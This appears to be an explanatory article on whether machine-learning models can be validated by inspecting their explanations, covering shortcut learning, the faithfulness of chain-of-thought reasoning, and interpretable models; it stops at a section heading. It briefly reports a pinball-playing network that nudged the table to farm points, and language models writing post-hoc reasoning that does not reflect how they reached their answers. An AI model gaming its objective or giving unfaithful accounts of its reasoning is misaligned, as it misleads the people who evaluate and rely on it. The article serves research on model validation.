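# Can a model be validated by checking that its explanations make sense?

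## What test sets measure and what explanations add

Validating a machine-learning model means finding out whether it is fit for its intended use. Such a model turns inputs into outputs, such as photographs into labels or questions into answers, using a procedure that a computer fitted to examples rather than one written by a person. The usual way to validate a model is to count how often it is right on examples not used to fit it. Some researchers also want to read the model's explanation and check whether the logic is reasonable. An explanation here is any account of why a model gave an output, such as a rule, a coloured map over an image or a page of written reasoning. Researchers disagree about how useful that check is, and the disagreement starts from what counting correct answers doesn't measure.

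### What a test score measures

Developers usually shuffle their data and split it in two. They fit the model to the larger part, the training set, and hold back the rest, the test set, until the fitting is over. They do this to catch a model that has merely memorised its examples, which will do well on the training set and badly on the test set.

A good test score predicts good performance later only if later cases resemble the held-back test cases. Statisticians express this as the assumption that both are independent draws from the same distribution (i.i.d.). Shuffling the data ensures that the test set resembles the training set, but nothing ensures that next year's inputs will resemble the test set. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) consider the i.i.d. assumption rarely justified in real-world settings.

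Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of ducks from photographs of hens. In 95% of the photographs its developers collected, the background matches the bird, with ducks on water and hens in a yard. The classifier ignores the bird and answers "duck" if there is water and "hen" if there isn't. It is right on every photograph where the background matches and wrong on every other, so its accuracy equals the share of photographs that match. On the test set, that is 95%. On a farm where both kinds of bird wander between pond and yard, the background matches in only half the photographs, and accuracy falls to 50%, no better than guessing at random.

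A classifier that goes by the shape of the bird and gets 5% of birds wrong on any background also scores 95% on the test set, and it still scores 95% on the farm. The test score can't be used to tell it apart from the classifier that detects water, and a bigger test set of the same kind won't help. Going from 1,000 photographs to 100,000 narrows the margin of error on that 95% from about 1.4 percentage points either way to about 0.14, but the score still estimates performance only on the developers' sort of photograph. Scoring the mismatched photographs separately would help, but that requires someone who already suspects that the classifier relies on the background.

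A shortcut is a pattern, like the water, that predicts the right answer in the available data but has no lasting connection to that answer. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this with drawings of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules would correctly classify a test set of the same kind: go by shape, count white pixels (the moons were smaller), or go by position. A simple neural network learned to go by position, so it did no better than guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere.

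Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds to make a dataset called Waterbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds had water behind them and 95% of landbirds had land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A standard image network trained on this data scored 97.3% on average when each combination of bird and background was weighted by its share of the training set, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations. A network that used only the background would have scored zero on that combination, so this one had also learned something about birds. Real shortcuts are often partial in this way, and an average score hides them as well as it hides total ones.

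Test sets have a separate problem with language models, whose training data is so large that it can include the test questions or close copies of them. The test then no longer measures performance on unseen questions. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a benchmark meant to test reasoning can in this way become a test of recall. They conclude that accuracy on final answers is too ambiguous to be the only evidence of how a model reasons.

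### The proposed remedy

An explanation might reveal what the duck classifier relies on when the test score cannot. A map of the pixels that influenced its output would highlight the pond rather than the duck. A person who saw the map would know that ducks also walk on land, and would reject the classifier without needing a photograph of a duck in a yard. Explanations are appealing because they let people apply their knowledge of cases missing from the data.

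Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) write in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* that the error on held-back data is "only a proxy for the true error", because the data and the way people labelled it may not match the conditions in which the model is used. They say human inspection of an interpretable model "can be a good complement" to measuring that error, but do not suggest that it could replace the test set. One of their examples is an image classifier that recognised horses largely by a copyright tag on the photographs.

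What there is to inspect depends on the model. Three kinds of explanation come up again and again.

A transparent model is simple enough for a person to see how it computes its output. One example is a list of rules such as "if the patient is over 65 and short of breath, predict high risk". The model is its own explanation, so a reader can read every rule, including odd ones like a rule that lowers a pneumonia patient's predicted risk because they have asthma.

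Most neural networks are far too large to read directly, so people use post-hoc explanations, which come afterwards or from a separate method. The most common kind is feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. It might be a heatmap with the hull in red for a photograph labelled "boat", or the word "dreadful" in bold for a film review.

A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a language model produces before its answer, such as "the third side is 13 cm, so the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm". It is the easiest of the three to read and looks the most like a person's reasons. The same network produces both the text and the answer, but that alone doesn't show that the answer depends on the text.

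A test set checks how well a model captures the relationships in the data, which Singh, Ha and Yu (2021) call predictive accuracy in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*. When an explanation is separate from the model, a reader must also consider its descriptive accuracy, or how well it captures what the model has learned. A heatmap that highlights the pond counts against the duck classifier only if the heatmap's descriptive accuracy is high. If it is low, the heatmap may be at fault.

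### Plausible, faithful, valid

"The explanation makes sense" can mean at least three things. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separated two of them. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately represents the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Their example is a system with an extra component that writes explanations and that developers have trained on explanations written by people. Its explanations will tend to sound right because the training rewarded it for sounding like those examples, but nothing ties them to the model's actual decision. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation faithful.

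Faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a determined critic can always find an input where the explanation and the model diverge. They prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or region of inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts both of their definitions and their view that faithfulness is graded.

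The remaining property, validity, depends only on the reasoning, not on the model behind it. Reasoning is valid if each step follows from the previous ones. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) give the example of a text that starts from Einstein's birth in 1879 and his death at age 76, then concludes that he died in 1965. The last step is invalid because the earlier ones lead to 1955. In mathematics, validity mostly means correct calculation. A heatmap has no steps, so validity in this sense doesn't apply to it. The nearest equivalent is whether the highlighted region should influence the answer.

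Lee and Hockenmaier found that many authors use "faithful" for text that is consistent with the question and with its own earlier steps, which is close to validity, while others use it for text that matches the model's internal process. Only a match with the internal process could show what the model will do next. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, list sound logic among their criteria for a faithful chain of thought but concede that it can't be a strict requirement, because a model may itself reason badly. Nwadike and colleagues treat faithfulness and validity as separate properties, and note that a chain of thought can reflect exactly what the model relied on and still be wrong.

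All eight combinations are possible. The table below gives an example of each, using a question from Barez and colleagues about the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The correct answer is 30 cm. The copied-hint example is also from Barez and colleagues, and the other rows are invented.

| Plausible | Faithful | Valid | What the model did | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
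| Yes | Yes | Yes | Computed the third side, then the sum | √(25 + 144) = 13, so 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 |
| Yes | Yes | No | Added 25 and 144 wrongly and carried on | 25 + 144 = 159, √159 ≈ 12.6, so the perimeter is 29.6 |
| Yes | No | Yes | Recalled 30 from its training data | √(25 + 144) = 13, so 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 |
| Yes | No | No | Copied 32 from a wrong hint in the question | √(25 + 144) = 13, so 5 + 12 + 13 = 32 |
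| No | Yes | Yes | Did the final sum in binary | 101 + 1100 + 1101 = 11110 |
| No | Yes | No | Picked the only round number on offer | 30 is the only round number, so 30 |
| No | No | Yes | Recalled 30 from its training data | 101 + 1100 + 1101 = 11110 |
| No | No | No | Recalled 30 from its training data | A triangle has three sides, so 30 |

Plausibility depends on who is reading. An engineer might find the binary convincing, while a careful reader would catch 159. Readers can check validity from the text alone, but they can't check faithfulness that way, because the model that computed 30 and the model that recalled it wrote the same line. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), an experimental study of small models, notes that a consistent chain could be genuine step-by-step reasoning or a story added after the fact. To find out which, an experimenter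 has to change a step and see whether the answer changes with it. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a test collection for this problem, uses the term "post-hoc reasoning" for steps that a model builds to justify an answer already fixed.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should not judge faithfulness by eye, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. A reader's approval measures plausibility instead. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it. They suggest that this may be the worst case of all.

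### One answer or the whole model

How much that matters depends on what the reader is trying to validate. Someone who wants to know whether this triangle has a perimeter of 30 cm can check the derivation. If the premises are true and every step is valid, the answer is correct. It makes no difference that the model recalled it, because the reader has in effect redone the work.

Someone who wants to use the model on ten thousand triangles, most of which nobody will check, needs to know whether the process that produced this answer will also produce the others. A valid derivation is no evidence of that if the model recalled its answer, because the next triangle may not be in its memory. For this purpose, the derivation must be faithful. Even an invalid derivation, which can't establish the answer, is very informative about the model if it is faithful.

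An explanation can even help users judge single answers without showing how the model reached them. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system whose heatmaps highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve. But every heatmap would misrepresent what the model relied on, so better decisions by users don't prove that the explanations are faithful.

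Validating a model by its explanations also relies on the assumption that future cases will resemble the ones checked. A heatmap or a chain of thought explains one output. A reviewer who approves fifty explanations and then trusts the model with the remaining cases is generalising from a sample, as they would be with a test set. If the sample contains no ducks in yards, the reviewer has to guess how the model handles them. That guess is better informed than one based on test results alone, since the reviewer may have learned which features the model uses. A transparent model avoids this particular problem because a reader can inspect how its rule applies to cases that have not yet come up.

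So the dispute depends on four factual questions. Are explanations faithful, and if only some are, which ones? Does valid logic go with right answers often enough that finding one is a reason to expect the other? Can readers tell valid reasoning from reasoning that merely sounds good, especially on problems they could not solve themselves? And does any link between explanation and model last through further training, when developers may reward the model for explanations that read well?

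## The case for reading explanations as well as scores

The researchers who make this case would keep the test set. Montavon and colleagues recommend inspection as a complement to measuring error, and call interpretation a "key ingredient of a robust validation procedure". Models with very different strategies can get the same score, as the example of the ducks and hens showed. An explanation lets a person who knows the subject see which strategy a model uses and judge whether it will keep working.

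The argument assumes that the explanation is faithful and that the reader can recognise a bad strategy. The best evidence for it is a small set of cases in which both assumptions seem to have been true.

### Horses and a copyright tag

Researchers call a model that gets right answers from the wrong cues a Clever Hans, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading his questioners' faces and could not answer when he could not see them.

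The best-known machine equivalent also involves horses. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs covering 20 kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that describes small patches all over a photograph, pools the descriptions into one long list of numbers and applies a linear rule to it. The other was a deep neural network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection.

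The table gives their average precision on three kinds of object. Average precision is 100% when a classifier ranks every photograph of the object above every photograph without it.

| Object | Fisher vector classifier | Neural network | What the Fisher vector heatmaps highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% | Wool, and some of the grass |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% | Water below the boat |
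| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% | A copyright tag in the bottom-left corner |

The scores alone show which model is better for sheep, but the two models score nearly the same for horses, so a developer looking only at the scores would have had little reason to prefer either.

The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, a feature attribution method. It takes the model's score for "horse" and divides it among the units one layer down, in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats the division until it reaches the pixels. If a unit with a relevance of 8 received 3 from one input and 1 from another, those inputs get relevances of 6 and 2. Apart from a correction term that keeps the arithmetic stable, the division preserves the total relevance, so the pixel scores R add up to the model's output, f(x) = ΣR.

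The network's heatmaps traced the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's were hottest in a corner where many of the horse photographs carried a copyright tag. A follow-up paper, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), reported that about a fifth of the horse photographs carried the tag and that it had gone unnoticed for almost a decade.

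The researchers also tested the heatmap by editing photographs. When they cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier classified it as a horse. These edits are better evidence than the heatmap, because the results would have been different if the heatmap had misrepresented the classifier.

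Still, the tag can't account for the whole score, since four in five horse photographs don't have one. Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted the classifier's heatmaps into groups and found four strategies. Two relied on the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. The third relied on hurdles and other show-jumping scenery, and the fourth on an actual horse and rider. Like the bird network in the previous section, this classifier had learned some relevant features along with its shortcuts.

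The boats allowed a similar test. Bach and colleagues saw that the Fisher vector heatmaps emphasised the water and predicted that the classifier would do much worse with boats on land. In the follow-up, both models were given a photograph of a shipwreck on land. The network still treated the wreck's outline as evidence of a boat, but the Fisher vector classifier scored the image strongly against "boat" and labelled it "aeroplane". This is only one photograph, but the result matched the prediction made from the heatmaps.

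Relying on the background isn't always a fault, though. The same classifier used rail tracks to recognise trains and tableware to recognise dining tables, which Bach and colleagues thought made perfect sense. A clue is a shortcut only if it will be missing where people use the model. The heatmap shows which clue the model used, but the reader has to know that boats are often out of the water and that trains are seldom off their tracks.

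### What the inspection missed

The neural network did very well in the 2015 comparison. Bach and colleagues concluded that such networks base their decisions on the object and ignore its context. Four years later, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the network also relied on a shortcut.

The network accepted only square images, so its developers had padded the photographs by repeating their border pixels. Aeroplane photographs mostly have plain sky at the edges, so their padding was a uniform blue, and the network had learned to use that padding as a sign of an aeroplane. When Lapuschkin and colleagues changed the padding style, the network's output changed a great deal.

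Manual inspection of heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object had missed this. Spectral relevance analysis revealed it by grouping the model's heatmaps by similarity, so that a person could look at a few clusters rather than thousands of pictures. The aeroplane heatmaps fell into unusually distinct groups, one of which highlighted the padding. The case for using explanations still holds, but the case for having a person look through them one by one is weaker. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe expert inspection of single heatmaps as laborious and hard to scale.

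Their other example is a network that played the Atari game Pinball at a level beyond human players. After long training, its heatmaps concentrated on a few high-scoring switches and no longer highlighted the flippers. The network had learned to move the ball next to a switch and then nudge the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over it indefinitely. A real pinball machine would have detected the nudging and ended the turn. Someone watching the game might notice the nudging, but Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that it would take many more games to realise that the network ignored the flippers altogether. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the network was meant to score points in that program or to play pinball as it is played on a real table.

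### Two classifiers with the same score

Equal scores can also hide different strategies in text classification. In *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) trained two classifiers to sort messages from internet discussion groups by topic. One was a neural network that read words in short runs and represented each word as a list of numbers reflecting how people use it. The other was a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, which received only the word counts for each message.

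The network and the other classifier were about equally accurate. Arras and colleagues used relevance propagation to attribute each decision to individual words in the message. The network relied mostly on a few keywords, while the other classifier relied on regularities in the word counts. They judged the network easier for people to understand.

This shows that the classifiers use different strategies, but not that the less readable one is faulty. A rule that draws on many small regularities may classify new messages as accurately as one that draws on a few keywords, even if it is much harder to read. To show that the less readable classifier is worse, someone would have to test both on messages from other sources.

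Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, did that with messages from the same collection. They introduced LIME, a feature attribution method that needs no access to a model's insides. To explain why a classifier labelled a message "atheism", LIME makes thousands of copies of the message with random words deleted and runs the classifier on each one. It then fits a simple linear formula g that predicts the classifier's output f from the words that remain. Among formulas with a limited number of words, it looks for the one that minimises

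Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where z is an altered copy and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as the copy gets less like the original. The words with the largest coefficients in g are the explanation. It describes the classifier's behaviour near this message and may not hold for others.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes a classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94.0% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanations listed words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

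Ribeiro and colleagues prepared a second version of the classifier after removing many such features by hand. It scored 88.6% on the held-back messages, lower than the original. They then collected 819 web pages on each of the two subjects as a stand-in for real-world data. The original classifier got 57.3% of these right, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the cleaned one got 69.0%, so anyone choosing by the test score would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

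They next asked whether ordinary readers could pick the better classifier. They recruited people online who knew a little about religion but were not machine-learning experts, 100 for each explanation method. Each person saw explanations from both classifiers side by side, with at most six words for each of six documents, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. People were good at picking the cleaned classifier with every method, but LIME with carefully chosen documents worked best.

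In a further experiment, such readers repaired the bad classifier. They crossed out words that seemed irrelevant, Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier without those words, and new readers then crossed out more. Three rounds took just under 11 minutes of reading in total and removed about 200 words on average. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the readers didn't know about those pages.

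The newsgroup case is the most convincing of these because fresh data showed which classifier was better, and the readers' judgement agreed. But it was an easy test, since most people can see that "Posting" is no evidence of atheism, and few real faults are so obvious.

A simulation by the same researchers covers a case where test scores don't help in choosing between two models. They added ten meaningless features to a set of product reviews. Each feature was twice as common in one class as in the other, but only in the data available to developers. They then trained pairs of random forests, which are models that combine many decision trees. The two models in each pair had accuracies within 0.1% of each other on the developers' data and at least 5% apart on later data. A simulated reader who distrusted the meaningless features picked the better model more reliably with LIME than with a simpler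 explanation method. However, the simulated reader recognised every meaningless feature it came across, and a person might not.

### Huskies in the snow

In the paper's most famous experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

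The subjects were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten of the classifier's predictions without explanations. Eight were right, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow, labelled "husky", and a husky on snow, labelled "wolf". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten photographs with LIME explanations, which showed only the patches that had counted towards each prediction, and answered the same questions again.

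| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Three independent evaluators read the students' written answers and decided by majority who had mentioned the snow.

The explanations clearly helped the students identify the cue, but their effect on trust is harder to determine. All the students judged a bad classifier, so the experiment can't show whether they became more discerning or more suspicious in general. A second group that saw explanations from a sound classifier would have helped. Even before the explanations, 17 of the 27 students didn't trust the classifier, and nearly half had thought of the snow after seeing just ten photographs, two of them chosen to reveal its role. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small.

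### Faults that looked wrong

In all of these cases, someone noticed the fault because an explanation looked wrong. People could see that a copyright tag is not part of a horse, a message header is not an opinion about God, and snow is not part of a wolf. The asthma rule in the pneumonia model stood out in the same way. A computer had to bring the padding to people's attention, but even then it counted as a fault only once a person saw a cluster of heatmaps lit up at the edges.

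This check would miss any fault whose explanation looks reasonable, or that the explanation doesn't reveal. Published cases can't show how common such faults are, because they include only faults that someone found.

Suppose that 100 models have good test scores and 20 of them rely on a shortcut. A reviewer who reads their explanations rejects 15 of the 20, along with 8 of the 80 sound models because their explanations look odd. Of the 77 models that pass, 5 are faulty, or about 6%, compared with 20% before the review. If the reviewer catches only 5 of the 20 and still rejects 8 sound models, then 15 of the 87 that pass are faulty, or about 17%, and 8 of the 13 rejected models are sound. The value of the review therefore depends on how often reviewers catch faulty models and how often they reject sound ones. The horse, newsgroup and husky cases show that a reviewer can catch a fault, but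 they don't establish either rate.

An odd explanation can also result from the limits of the method that produced it. Du, Liu and Hu (2018), in *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*, list model validation first among the uses of explanations. One of their examples is an analysis showing that three question-answering models often ignored important parts of the question and relied on irrelevant words. But they warn that when an explanation is surprising, it is extremely hard to tell whether the cause is a problem in the model or a limitation of the explanation method. Other researchers have since tested attribution methods directly, with mixed results.

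### The check in practice

Industry teams already do something like this. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies, in fields including banking, healthcare and transport. Many said they could not trust aggregate statistics as the only way to validate a model.

Teams commonly ranked the features that drove most of a model's decisions and asked whether the list was plausible. One consultant found that the top few were usually banal and that the surprises began around the fifth or sixth. Teams also built test cases with known right behaviour and looked for odd ones. They often brought in what Hong and colleagues call "model breakers", people such as doctors or business analysts who know the subject well enough to object. Before building a model, data scientists and auditors in some regulated companies wrote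 down what each feature meant and why using it would not break the law.

One interviewee's team went further and built readers' expectations into the model by constraining the direction of effects. For example, a higher grade average could never lower a candidate's predicted result. The team could then guarantee this behaviour to users instead of asking them to infer it from a sample of explanations.

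The interviews also contain warnings. Several participants were uneasy about LIME and similar tools. One had found LIME "highly volatile", with results that changed with the random seed. Another used the word "superstition" for clients' firm but false beliefs about their own business. If a model departs from a superstition, its explanation will look wrong to the client because the client is mistaken. Many participants also said that persuading colleagues to trust a model often took priority in their interpretability work, and an explanation chosen for that purpose only has to be plausible.

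Hong and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and looked for people with interpretability experience, so the interviews can't show how common these habits are. The study also doesn't measure whether teams that check plausibility end up with better models.

Regulators have been asking for similar checks for longer. In 2004 the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on principles for validating models that predict a chemical's properties, such as its toxicity, from its structure. Under one principle, a model should come with measures of how well it fits and predicts. Under another, it should come with "a mechanistic interpretation, if possible", such as an account of how a particular group of atoms might damage a cell. The words "if possible" mean that regulators can accept a model that predicts well for reasons nobody has worked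 out.

US bank supervisors took a similar approach in 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on the risks of relying on models. For the three main parts of validation, banks were to evaluate a model's "conceptual soundness", which covers its design, assumptions and choice of variables, monitor the model in use, and compare its outputs with what actually happened. The chemistry and banking documents both called for reviewing a model's logic as well as measuring its performance. Both date from before deep neural networks became common, when a reviewer could more often expect to read the model itself.

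### When an interpretation counts as evaluation

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) also argue that interpretation counts as a kind of evaluation in its own right, but only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

A claim is falsifiable if a test could prove it wrong. "The classifier answers 'horse' because of the tag" is falsifiable, but "the classifier attends to relevant regions" probably isn't. A claim is reproducible if the same mechanism appears in repeated runs and on somewhat different inputs. It is predictive if it specifies what the model will do in untested conditions.

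Lee and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a translation system. To translate "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, the system has to give the doctor a gender, and it uses the masculine. Suppose a researcher finds a single unit in the network that causes this choice, and that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The unit might detect doctors, which would mean the system infers gender from profession, or it might detect men, which would be unobjectionable. Both interpretations fit all the training data. Telling them apart requires sentences unlike those in the training data, about women who are doctors or men who aren't.

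So the coincidence that lets a model learn a shortcut can also keep a reader from identifying the shortcut. A reviewer who sees only examples like the training data may accept the innocent interpretation and approve the model.

Lee and colleagues assess four families of methods against their conditions, and none meets all three.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
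| Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into a large dictionary of features | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which base their answers on concepts that experts have labelled | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention, the weights a network gives to different parts of its input | No | No | No |
| Probing, which trains a small classifier to detect information inside a network | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

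These verdicts apply to whole families, and a particular finding can do better than its family. The copyright tag finding does well on all three counts, mainly because of the tests that followed the heatmap. If cutting out the tag had left the classifier's answer unchanged, that would have refuted the claim. The hot corner appeared in the average of many horse heatmaps, not just in one. The claim also led to the correct prediction that the classifier would label a car with a tag as a horse. Without the edited photographs, the odd-looking heatmap would have been a good reason to suspect the classifier, but the suspicion would still have needed testing.

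## The case for using only models that can be read directly

A heatmap correctly showed that the classifier relied on the copyright tag, but researchers had to edit photographs to confirm this. Some people would rather developers avoid this problem by using only models simple enough to read. No separate explanation could then misrepresent the model, and a reviewer could check its logic directly.

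Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for using only models that can be read directly, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues against using black boxes for decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment, where mistakes do serious harm. A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret.

### Why a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere

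Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, readable model that reproduces most of what the black box does. If it matched the black box completely, people could use it instead. So as long as people still need the black box, the explanation must be wrong somewhere.

Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the black box on 90% of cases, and concludes that nobody can trust it. A reviewer usually can't tell which 10% of cases the explanation gets wrong. If 100 patients in 1,000 have asthma, it could match the black box on the other 900 and be wrong about every patient with asthma. Rudin's conclusion seems too strict if the errors are scattered at random, since people accept 90% accuracy in many other things.

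Matching the outputs doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. Suppose a black box predicts arrests from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data Rudin has studied, so a second model could match the predictions fairly well with a rule based on race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica mistook this kind of match for evidence of how COMPAS works. COMPAS is a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a model that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal record. If so, people who relied on ProPublica's model to judge COMPAS were misled about how it calculates its scores.

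Heatmaps can also contain too little information to check a model's reasoning. Rudin shows a photograph of a Siberian husky with two almost identical heatmaps, one marking the evidence that it is a husky and the other the evidence that it is a transverse flute. Each shows which parts of the picture mattered, but not what the network did with them.

A transparent model is its own explanation, so checking the explanation checks the model.

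### The price in accuracy

Many people choose black boxes because they expect them to be more accurate. Rudin calls this trade-off a myth, at least for tables of data whose columns mean something, such as age or number of arrests. One of her examples is a rule list that a computer fitted to records from Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
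- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On that county's data the list is about as accurate as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs.

Rudin also gives a reason to expect such models to exist. When data is limited, many different models usually score close to the best, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that at least one is simple. She offers this as a conjecture, and much of her evidence comes from problems she has worked on herself, in healthcare, criminal justice, electricity supply and credit. She had not yet encountered a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. She suggests a rule that would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well,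 which is weaker than the demand in her title.

### Adding up curves

Additive models handle quantities more smoothly than rule lists and are still readable. They have one curve for each feature. To make a prediction, the computer looks up the patient's value on each curve and adds up the results:

log-odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃) + …

The log-odds of an event with probability P is ln(P / (1 − P)). β₀ is a baseline, and each f is a curve fitted to the data. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. The formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) turns a total s back into a probability.

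Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted a model of this kind to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The table below works through the example of an 86-year-old patient with asthma and a fever above 41.5 °C. The baseline, age and fever scores are rounded from their paper. The asthma scores are invented, and the example assumes that the patient's other features add nothing.

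| | As fitted | Asthma curve removed | Asthma curve redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Fever above 41.5 °C | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Asthma | −0.30 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Total log-odds | −1.15 | −0.85 | −0.55 |
| Probability of death | 24% | 30% | 37% |

The first column is the model's whole calculation for this patient, so a doctor who objects to the −0.30 is objecting to a number that actually lowered the prediction from 30% to 24%.

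A plain sum can't capture how features combine. For example, cancer adds more to the risk of young pneumonia patients than of old ones. Plain additive models were significantly less accurate than more complex ones, so Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, added a small number of terms that each depend on two features. A reader can inspect each of these terms as a coloured grid. The pneumonia model has 46 curves and 10 such grids. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor, was 0.858 on the test set, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression.

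### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large healthcare project compared models for predicting deaths from pneumonia, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression.

The researchers had also trained a less accurate system that produced readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying. They asked the doctors about it at the next project meeting, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so they usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that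 these patients died less often than others.

A hospital that used this pattern to decide admissions would send asthmatics home, depriving them of the care that had kept them alive. Testing did not reveal this danger because the test patients came from the same records as the training patients, so the asthmatics among them had also received intensive care and tended to survive. The rule improved a model's test score, and correcting it would probably have lowered the score slightly.

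The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the pattern too. They knew how to remove it, for example by retraining without asthmatic patients. They worried more about what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for instance, a network might recommend sending them home too. So they chose logistic regression despite its lower accuracy. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but they could see the weight and change it from negative to zero or positive.

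Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues' additive model learned the asthma pattern again from one of the original datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. They describe repairing the model by deleting the asthma curve or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. The last two columns of the table show the effect of these repairs. In the model's curves, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps for the same reason. The original researchers had missed both patterns, even though some of their models were readable.

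Nobody could test the repaired model on asthmatics who stayed at home, because keeping them out of hospital to collect the data would have been unethical. The claim that the repair improves the model therefore depends on medical knowledge, and whoever redraws the curve has to choose its height without data.

The original curve is still suitable for some purposes. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the unrepaired model suits a health insurer, which wants to know how patients fare under the usual care. The model needs repair only if doctors will use it to decide who gets that care. In both cases, the curve is faithful to the model because it is part of the calculation. But a person still has to judge whether the logic is reasonable, and researchers have tested experimentally how well people do that.

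### When a true weight misleads

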